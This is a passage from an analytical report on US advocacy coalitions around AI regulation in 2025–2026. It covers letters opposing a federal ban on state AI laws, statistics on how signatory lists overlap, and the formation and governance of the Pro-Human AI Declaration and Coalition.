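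Encode and ARI both signed in May 2025, but neither name is on the June list. Two days earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had published a protest by state lawmakers against the same bill, so the missing names do not show that the two groups had accepted the trade. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, signed with Demand Progress. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-September, when the Senate was working on its own framework.

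### Twenty organisations and three demands

On 16 September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, 20 organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate. The text, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), is the clearest statement so far of what AI safety groups and their allies want from a federal law. They made three demands:

- The government, and not AI companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
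- Independent evaluators should test advanced models and examine how companies develop them, and companies should have no choice about it. The tests should come before a company uses a model internally as well as before release.
- Federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed.

Safety organisations made up a large part of the list. They included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, the Secure AI Project, FAR.AI and Encode. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and Common Cause, which lobby for consumers or for open government, had older reputations in Washington. Common Sense Media and Design It For Us, a youth-led group, represented children and young people. The list also included CommonDefense.us, which organises progressive veterans, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that promotes marriage. Five people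 signed as individuals, including Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law.

The signatories called these demands a minimum. They mentioned whistleblower protections and stricter rules on children's chatbots only as other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies therefore signed a text whose demands left out their best-known cause. This was generous of them, because a senator could meet all three demands and do nothing about chatbots.

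The wording was blunter than in the earlier letters. The signatories told senators that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", a statement that a consumer group's lobbyist would probably not have signed in 2023.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that within two weeks the White House had reached a voluntary accord with six AI companies that included independent audits. The letter's signatories had asked for mandatory rules because they did not trust voluntary ones. Design It For Us kept pressing Congress through a public petition, *Tell Congress*, which also asks Congress to let regulators block dangerous models.

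A week before the Senate letter, 28 organisations had asked Trump to publish the government's secret framework for reviewing frontier models before release. ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The list of signatories (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) includes Americans for Prosperity, which had argued in January for overriding the state laws that many of the others were defending. Both sides could support publication without giving anything up. The signatories also accepted that confidentiality or national security might justify withholding parts of the framework.

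### The institutes that were absent

No AI ethics institute signed the letter to the Senate. The AI Now Institute, Data & Society, Gebru's institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, were among those that did not sign. All four had joined the People's AI Action Plan in July 2025. More than 90 organisations launched that plan in response to Trump's AI plan. The AI Now Institute lists 88 of them, including the Service Employees International Union and groups fighting pollution in Memphis, and none of the 88 is mainly an AI safety organisation.

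The two texts have little in common. The People's AI Action Plan called for good jobs, clean and affordable energy, safe online spaces for children and relief from technology monopolies. It also called for communities to be able to refuse some uses of AI altogether. It left each member to work on policies separately, so it contained no clause a senator could vote on. The September text had three clauses and did not mention jobs, discrimination or electricity.

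It isn't known whether the September organisers invited the ethics institutes, so their absence may not have been a refusal. AI Now and Data & Society probably didn't object to the other signatories, since in June they had signed Demand Progress's letter, which mentioned biological weapons, alongside the Alliance for Secure AI. The sentence about existential risk is a more likely obstacle. Some on the left also doubted the motives behind the alarm. The day before the letter, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI could be the real reason for a slowdown.

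No union signed the safety groups' September letter either, although the Future of Life Institute had joined labour's letter on workers' rights that spring. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the Future of Life Institute was added after the organisers, who included the AFL-CIO's technology institute, had sent the letter to Congress.

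### A letter with a threat attached

In October some campaigners shifted their attention from legislators to midterm candidates. Guardrails Action, which had signed the June letter, told politicians they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

The same day, Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the Guardrails Alliance, a political spending group, would spend $1.2 million on advertisements against two Republicans and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California. All three had support from Leading the Future, an industry group that has raised more than $140 million. In April, 14 organisations had urged Gomez and other Democrats to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement (Tech Oversight Project, 2026, *COALITION LETTER*).

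Politicians can ignore an ordinary sign-on letter without consequences, and this campaign tried to change that. The Alliance's advertising budget was only about $400,000 a race, which a candidate with industry money could have outspent. But the campaigners had other resources besides money. After pressure from technology workers, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just withdrawn a $25 million donation to Leading the Future, about twenty times the Alliance's total advertising budget.

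### Counting the names

Four lists of signatories can show whether the same organisations kept signing: those of the May 2025 letter, the People's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the June 2026 letter and the September 2026 letter to the Senate. The overlap between two lists is the number of organisations on both divided by the number on at least one. A group and its lobbying or educational arm count here as one organisation, but local chapters count separately.

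The May letter has 141 names, the People's AI Action Plan has 88, and 37 organisations are on both. That makes 192 different names (141 + 88 − 37), of which 19% are on both lists.

| Pair of lists | On both | On either | Overlap | Share of the shorter list that is on the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 and People's Plan | 37 | 192 | 19% | 42% |
| May 2025 and June 2026 | 44 | 235 | 19% | 32% |
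| People's Plan and June 2026 | 30 | 196 | 15% | 34% |
| May 2025 and September 2026 | 7 | 154 | 5% | 35% |
| June 2026 and September 2026 | 8 | 150 | 5% | 40% |
| People's Plan and September 2026 | 5 | 103 | 5% | 25% |

The September letter overlaps with each of the others by only 5%, but much of the gap between it and the other pairs is due to the size of the lists. A list of 20 names can overlap with a list of 141 by at most 14%, even if all 20 are on both. The last column corrects for this. It shows that between a quarter and two fifths of the September letter's signatories were on each of the other lists, about the same as for the other pairs.

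Twenty organisations are on all three of the longer lists, forming a stable core that is not centred on AI safety. They include two large unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the Service Employees International Union, as well as the Consumer Federation of America, Data & Society, Fight for the Future and TechEquity. Only three of the twenty, Demand Progress, the Economic Security Project and Public Citizen, are also on the September list. These three link the labour and consumer groups with the safety groups, and none is mainly an AI organisation.

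The safety groups have a smaller core of their own. Encode, ARI and the Future of Life Institute signed both a November 2024 letter to Congress and the letter to the Senate two years later. The first letter, from eleven organisations, asked Congress to finish its bipartisan AI bills (SIIA, 2024), but Congress adjourned without passing them. SIIA, the software industry's trade association, signed only the first letter, as one would expect of an industry body asked to support mandatory audits.

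Signatures are weak evidence of commitment. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), the November letter against the ban in the defence bill, repeats much of the May text and lists all but two of the 141 May signatories. Such a high return rate is implausible for groups this busy, so Demand Progress probably carried the old signatures over unless somebody objected. When the organisers wrote a new text in June 2026, fewer than a third of the May signatories were on it. The lists also depend on whom an organiser thinks of inviting, so a change in names may only reflect a change of mailing list.

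### Would the ban have failed without them?

A ban on state AI laws would have taken powers away from state officials, which gave them their own reason to oppose it. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* (2025). More than 290 state lawmakers also did. Republican senators have good reason to worry more about their own state's attorney general than about a progressive group in Washington.

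The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a large majority to oppose the ban in the defence bill, but Republicans controlled both chambers, so Republican doubters decided the matter. Some in Trump's own movement shared their doubts. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a May 2026 letter from the conservative group Humans First, in which more than 60 Trump allies asked him for mandatory testing of AI models.

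This seems to me

 the better account of why the ban failed, but it leaves room for the letters. The progressive signatories of the May 2025 letter had little hold on Republican senators. The religious and child safety groups of 30 June had much more, and their refusal took away the compromise that would have let doubtful Republicans vote for the ban. Advocates also worked with the officials. MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, announced the lawmakers' protest on behalf of ARI, so the officials' opposition was not wholly separate from the campaign.

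Party affiliation explains less in California, where Democrats held every important post and Newsom vetoed one Democratic bill but signed another. Both outcomes depended on his own preferences, and the sponsors won his signature by moving closer to what he wanted.

AI safety has since become a more partisan issue in Washington. Colvin reports that Trump dismissed the warnings of September 2026 as a "HOAX" while likely Democratic presidential candidates competed to take them seriously. In *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, Mills (2026) writes that leading Democrats demanded restrictions in November after reports of alarm inside the AI companies. Safety groups may gain Democratic support for the laws they want but lose the conservative allies who helped them in 2025, which would be a bad trade if Congress remains closely divided.

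### Trust, information, joint action and durability among the signatories

The letters' main strength was that signing them required very little trust. Gebru's institute could sign with Encode, and Americans for Prosperity with Demand Progress, because no signatory had to rely on another afterwards. A respectable share of signatories, around a third, carried over from one list to another, but there is no sign that this led to deeper cooperation between the ethics and safety camps, whose institutes were apart again in September 2026.

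Information moved quickly when a vote was near. A House committee approved the ten-year ban on 14 May 2025, and five days later 141 organisations had signed an analysis of it. In June the signatories criticised the Cruz and Blackburn compromise in detail during the final hours of negotiation. Somebody must have shared drafts and warnings privately, though only the results are public.

The letters produced more joint action than their loose form would suggest. The groups refused a counter-offer in June 2025, which few of the formal coalitions in the earlier cases had to do. But they were defending existing laws, and each camp had some law it wanted to keep. Far fewer groups signed on to ask Congress for a new law. Safety groups, unions and ethics institutes agreed that states should be free to regulate AI, but have not agreed on what the rules should say.

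Each letter campaign ended on the day its organisers sent the letter. New letters depend on a few staff at Demand Progress, Encode, Common Sense Media and ARI, who have kept organising them since 2024 largely because Congress and the White House kept reviving the ban. If the threat disappeared, or if two or three of these organisers lost their funding, no rule or office would oblige the 20 core organisations to work together again.

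## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the coalition that followed

Most sign-on letters start as a text that one organisation writes and circulates. The Future of Life Institute produced its 2023 and 2025 open letters this way, but it began its next project with a private meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. The meeting led to a public declaration in March, and in September the institute helped to found a formal alliance, the Pro-Human AI Coalition. The project went from meeting to alliance in under eight months, and some groups that took part in one stage did not take part in the next.

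### A guest list nobody had seen

About 90 people met in a Marriott hotel. The organisers' event page, the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), gives the dates as 26 to 28 January, but Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, puts the meeting in early January. Nguyen also reports that no guest knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had invited guests himself and had tried out the idea at an earlier meeting in Manhattan. The Chatham House Rule applied. Withholding the guest list was an extra precaution, and probably a useful one, since a union official who learned beforehand that Steve Bannon's associates were coming might have had to ask a board for permission to attend.

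The event page has short biographies of 100 people. Twelve of them worked for the institute and six for Worldview Studio, which helped run the event. Several of the others have since signed the declaration. Alan Minsky heads Progressive Democrats of America, which had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. Joe Allen was a correspondent for Bannon's show *War Room*. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, and Catherine Bracy helps run the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. Joann Bogard, from Indiana, began campaigning after her 15-year-old son died in 2019 attempting a "choking challenge" that was spreading on social media.

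Some of these people had experience of bringing rivals together. Beatrice Fihn led the campaign that won the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons. Demand Progress organised several of the letters against a ban on state AI laws. Colin McGlynn, who is part of the organisation, wrote in his biography that it considers everyone who worries about AI to be on the same side and believes the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety is bad for both.

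Organised labour had a smaller presence than the later publicity suggests. Only one of the 100 people listed a union body as an employer. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend, though she helped draft the text and had talked with Tegmark for months.

The organisers invited almost nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because she had seen corporate interests dominate other conferences through their size and money. One exception was Connor Leahy, a prominent critic of the large companies, whom the event page lists as chief executive of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up. In 2017, by contrast, the same institute invited Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis to its Asilomar conference. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, explained that former colleagues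 now ran companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, and that the American government, which could have restrained them, was backing them instead.

### What changed between January and March

Most of the declaration was written before the New Orleans meeting. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, describes several in-person workshops and then a gathering to ratify the result. At least 94% of those present approved each position, so among 90 people, five or six objected to the least popular one. Allen was surprised at how quickly the group agreed, and gave three examples: people should not leave lethal weapons to AI alone, companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and AI should not become a legal person. The published declaration has principles on children and on personhood, but the only weapons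 it mentions are those of mass destruction, so it does not include everything the group readily agreed on.

The principles on the event page match those the institute published on 4 March almost word for word. The event page lists Capability Honesty, which requires companies to describe their systems truthfully, under two headings. The published text lists it once, so it has 33 principles instead of 34. Dawn still counted 34 the day after the launch, so someone may have removed the duplicate very late.

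Two smaller changes matter more. On the event page, a line introducing the principles says that the signatories "agree with the spirit" of what follows. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* as published omits that line, so a group with doubts about one clause can no longer point to it. The event page also credits the preamble to the Future of Life Institute alone, but the published version does not. The preamble contains the angriest language in the document, including the charge that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity. Anyone who endorses the declaration now endorses the institute's words along with the principles that the meeting approved.

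The institute could have updated the event page after the meeting, so the comparison cannot show what the guests changed. Either way, a convener who brings a nearly finished text gets a result quickly, and the guests mostly decide whether to accept it.

### A clause for everyone

The 33 principles fall under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding the concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. Most of the camps can find their own cause among them. Safety groups got a call for off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on designs that copy or improve themselves. Unions got a demand for broadly shared prosperity. Parents got a demand that chatbots be tested before release for their effect on suicidal thoughts, and churches got a promise that AI will not displace family and faith. Digital rights groups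 got a right to delete personal data, even from companies' training sets.

The principle on superintelligence repeats the demand in the institute's October 2025 statement, for which the institute had sought signatures from individuals. This time the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies endorsed the demand as organisations, in a package that also contained measures they wanted.

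Under the method Stix and Maas proposed, two camps back a single measure for separate reasons. In the declaration, each camp also accepts the other camps' measures. This is easy in a statement of principles, because no signatory has to spend money or political favours on all 33. The drawback is that the declaration sets no priorities and gives legislators nothing to vote on.

Some of the principles will also conflict once somebody tries to turn them into law. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, backed a bill that would have required a parent's permission for children to open accounts with companion chatbots. Spitfire News reports that its opponents included people who object to age verification software and digital identity documents. The declaration's signatories never had to rank its principles. Supporters of the bill could cite the one on protecting children, while opponents could cite those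 on privacy and liberty.

Supporters of the declaration kept the freedom to explain it in their own way. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said that Silicon Valley and the federal government were engaged in a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. The campaign group Ekō, one of those that OpenAI subpoenaed, is seeking a million signatures for its petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, which blames Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other billionaires for getting "even more filthy rich". The two appeals differ so much that readers might not realize they concern the same document. Hathaway and Meyer saw the same "cooperative differentiation" among the peace groups of the 1980s.

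### From forty names to three hundred

More than 40 organisations backed the declaration on the first day, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. The institute at first told reporters that the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, was among them. But only the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, had signed, and The Verge had to correct its story. The mistake was probably innocent, but a union leader who answers to members would notice it.

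Within a few months the list had a little more than 300 entries, but more than a dozen names appear twice, so slightly fewer than 300 are distinct. The entries were collected through an open form and include travel businesses, design studios, a homebuilder, several individuals and one that reads only "Self". The total is some evidence of public interest but very weak evidence of organised support.

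The early names near the top of the list include Demand Progress's educational arm, the Economic Security Project and Public Citizen, the three organisations that connect the labour and consumer groups with the safety groups across the letters of 2025 and 2026. The AI ethics institutes are again absent, including the AI Now Institute, Data & Society, the Algorithmic Justice League and Timnit Gebru's institute. But Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and had attended Asilomar, signed as an individual. She is one of very few people to have publicly crossed the divide between the ethics and safety groups.

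Project Liberty Institute, which works on governing the digital economy, signed the declaration only in support of its "animating vision" and added a note that the provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration. Its president was running the coalition six months later.

The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a survey of 1,004 likely voters in February. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% preferred a future in which humans stay in charge of AI, while 10% preferred fast development with few rules. The wording favored the first option, which also promised protection for children, strong privacy rights and companies that answer for harm, while the second promised little except speed. The split by party is more useful, since people on both sides read the same questions. Trump voters chose the first option by 73% to 14%, and 89% of Harris voters chose it. These results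 gave Republican politicians some reason to reconsider their doubts that their own voters wanted regulation.

### Signing beside Steve Bannon

For a progressive group, the obvious objection to the declaration is that Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, also signed it. A teachers' union that signs alongside him may lead its own supporters to see him as a respectable partner, and he gives up nothing in return, because the text does not address immigration, voting rights or public schools. Conservatives have a similar complaint about Weingarten, whom many of them dislike intensely.

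Weingarten told Nguyen that she saw the signatories as a "key demanding coalition", an alliance of political opponents who share a demand. She said her union, acting alone, could press lawmakers on child safety only so far, but lawmakers would be nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some allies from the opposing side asked for the same thing. Allen compared AI to poison in the water supply, which most people would oppose whatever their party.

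Weingarten's argument holds up well for a sign-on text. Bannon already had a large audience and did not need a union's help to reach it, while Republican officials had little reason to listen to the union unless it had allies on the right. Religious and child safety groups showed how much such allies can matter when they rejected the Cruz and Blackburn compromise in June 2025. The objection is stronger when partners go beyond signing a text once and share a stage every month, appear in the same fundraising emails or have to answer for each other's statements.

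A group called Humans First tried to build a closer coalition. In March, close to 75 New Yorkers, from MAGA conservatives to progressive environmentalists, came to one of its meetings, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, was known for his work with the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump. Allen represented the conservative side. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that the coalition ended exactly a month later, when Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" with an "America First" AI policy, led by Amy Kremer, who came from the Tea Party movement.

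There had been signs of this earlier. Spitfire News noticed that the organisers called the group nonpartisan in the hall while its MAGA members filled its social media accounts. The reasons the two wings parted are not public, and one short-lived group proves little. But Ornstein and Allen both signed the declaration, which required much less of them than sharing an organisation. The split may even have been useful. A group with Sunrise veterans among its leaders could hardly have organised the letter from Trump allies that Humans First sent him in May.

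### A crowd of similar campaigns

Humans First was one of several groups with similar names trying to recruit largely the same people. Humans in Control calls itself an early-stage, bipartisan mass movement organisation. Its founder, Vael Gates, signed the declaration and previously helped build the field of technical AI safety research. The Young People's Alliance, another endorser, leads the Human-like AI Coalition, which seeks laws on AI companions. The Future of Life Institute has its own campaign, Protect What's Human, with an advertising budget of up to $8 million. Hardin lists Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina as the campaign's first states.

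These campaigns have not quarrelled in public, and their leaders endorsed the same principles, but they compete for volunteers, donors and attention. A worried parent in Michigan has no easy way to tell Humans First from Humans in Control, though only one is now openly conservative. PauseAI's trouble with its American namesake shows how damaging that confusion can become once the groups disagree.

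The declaration's website gives one of the campaigns an advantage, because its invitation to join a "pro-human mailing list" links to Protect What's Human, the institute's own campaign. Dozens of organisations put their names on the page, but anyone who signs up there joins a list that belongs to one of them. Ekō has been more open about this, since its petition collects addresses under Ekō's name.

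### The coalition's leaders and members

Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced the alliance on 15 September. Project Liberty, founded by the businessman Frank McCourt, already ran a network of more than 175 organisations concerned with AI and technology. The new coalition is smaller, with about 50 members across four continents, but has a more definite structure.

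Tomicah Tillemann, formerly president of Project Liberty Institute, is chief executive of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, and Lara Galinsky, formerly Project Liberty's head of partnerships, is executive director. The coalition lists them as co-founders with McCourt, Aguirre and Max Henderson of Ergo Impact, so three of the five founders came from Project Liberty. The steering committee consists of Project Liberty, the Future of Life Institute, Ergo Impact, the Omidyar Network and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded.

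The coalition divides its work into five streams:

- aligning the efforts of groups that work on state, federal and international AI policy
- designing a "pro-human AI stack", meaning the layers of technology from which developers could build safe and open systems
- helping countries other than the United States and China to coordinate
- testing which messages move people from concern to action
- creating demand for AI products that spread their economic benefits widely

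The work with middle-sized countries resembles the landmine campaign's work with Canada and Austria. The technology stream is unusual for an advocacy coalition. It suits the coalition's main backer, Project Liberty, which both campaigns and builds technology, but a church or a teachers' union has much less to contribute to it.

The membership has changed accordingly. In March the institute described the declaration's supporters as faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions, progressive advocacy groups and AI thinkers. In September Project Liberty described the coalition's members as working in technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building. The coalition's list does not include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers or the foundation run by Megan Garcia, one of the parents at New Orleans. Of the first eleven names on the list,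 which is alphabetical, only the American Security Foundation and the Center for AI and Digital Policy had endorsed the declaration as organisations. The other nine include the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital and an Oxford research group.

It isn't known whether the organisers invited the unions, and their absence could have an innocent explanation. A union may need months to approve a new affiliation, and one that has already signed the principles may see little to gain from a seat among think tanks. Mahoney's lobbyists faced similar choices. Still, the coalition's strongest claim to influence was that people like Weingarten and Bannon wanted the same rules, but its leadership includes no union, church, parents' group or conservative organisation.

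The coalition's website lists no budget, membership fee or voting rule. The voting rule matters because a coalition this large would rarely agree unanimously. If each member independently had a 90% chance of accepting a statement, 50 members would unanimously accept about one statement in 200, while a committee of five would unanimously accept 59%. A steering committee lets the coalition issue statements, but 45 or more organisations may then have their names attached to positions they never approved.

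So far the coalition has published its plans and a list of members, but no record of a law, company or vote that its members changed together. On 16 September, the day after the launch, 20 organisations sent the Senate their letter on binding safety rules. Two coalition members, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation, signed it under their own names. The timing is suggestive, although the letter's organisers had presumably been working on it for weeks, and the coalition could not have got 50 members to approve it in one day. Even so, the two members used a letter rather than the coalition to ask Congress for something specific.

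### Can a convener also pay and steer?

Javorsky's reason for keeping companies out of the New Orleans event was that size and money shape a discussion even when nobody intends it. That reasoning also applies to her employer, the Future of Life Institute, which has a large staff, an advertising budget in the millions and a record of grants to other campaigners. The institute chose the guests, supplied about an eighth of the people on the event page, wrote the preamble, commissioned the poll and hosts the text. It is also PauseAI's largest funder and has given money to Encode. Both groups would surely have endorsed the declaration anyway, but an outsider cannot count their endorsements as independent. At least 15 of the individual endorsers work for the institute.

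The institute also forms its own alliances. In the month of the launch, it announced a partnership with Florida, where Governor DeSantis directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Future of Life Institute's *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?* says this was the first formal partnership of its kind between a governor's office and a major AI safety group. The work may well help families, but Progressive Democrats of America, which signed the declaration, would probably not have chosen to work with DeSantis, and as far as is known, no one consulted the group.

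Still, somebody has to organise a coalition. None of the groups at the meeting would have paid for the others' hotel rooms, and the ethics and safety camps had rarely met for years. A rich convener with staff who specialise in faith groups and labour can do what Obach's coalition brokers did, on a far larger scale. The institute has never claimed to be neutral about superintelligence, but the findings of Cruz Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that this may not be a handicap.

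The move to a steering committee improves matters in one respect, by bringing together donors from inside and outside AI safety. The Omidyar Network is one of the foundations behind Humanity AI, which mostly supports work outside AI safety. It sits on the committee with the Future of Life Institute, and this is the clearest case yet of the two groups of donors governing something together. No single donor controls the committee's votes, at least on paper. But the members now depend on a few funders instead of one, and Project Liberty supplies the staff. The landmine campaign had a similar arrangement, which worked until its host foundation and its coordinator fell out.

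Allen warned the New Orleans group that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement" and that people could only inspire one. He thought neither money nor media would be enough. The coalition could easily address part of this worry by publishing its budget and voting rule, and by reserving some committee seats for organisations that none of the funders support. If a teachers' union or an evangelical association took one of those seats, that would be better evidence of trust than another hundred names on the website.

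### Early answers to the four questions

Bannon, Susan Rice, Glenn Beck and Richard Branson all backed the institute's statement in October 2025 and then the declaration in March, so some trust has lasted from one to the next. Guests who had expected friction in New Orleans agreed within days. They seem to trust the text, and perhaps Tegmark, who courted them one by one. There is less sign that they trust each other. Humans First could not hold its two wings together, and it is too early to tell whether the unions have refused to join the coalition or just haven't joined yet.

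People probably learned more from the private talks behind the declaration than they would have from a circulated letter. Weingarten, who had talked with Tegmark for months, said that her union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". The coalition's policy stream exists so that members can warn each other about hostile amendments, but whether they now do so is unknown. It will be tested when Congress next takes up a ban on state laws.

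The coalition has so far produced a text, a poll, a petition and separate campaigns. Agreeing on 33 principles across such a wide political range was an achievement, but no opponent has yet offered one camp its favourite principle in exchange for dropping the others. A federal law on children's chatbots that also overrode state AI laws would be such an offer. The parents, safety groups and privacy advocates would have to decide which of the 33 principles they were willing to give up.

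The coalition is less than three months old, so it is too early to say whether it will last. Its chief executive, committee and multiple funding sources give it a better start than an open letter has. The same features also make it depend on a handful of donors, who have not said how long they intend to fund it, and this makes its prospects harder to judge.
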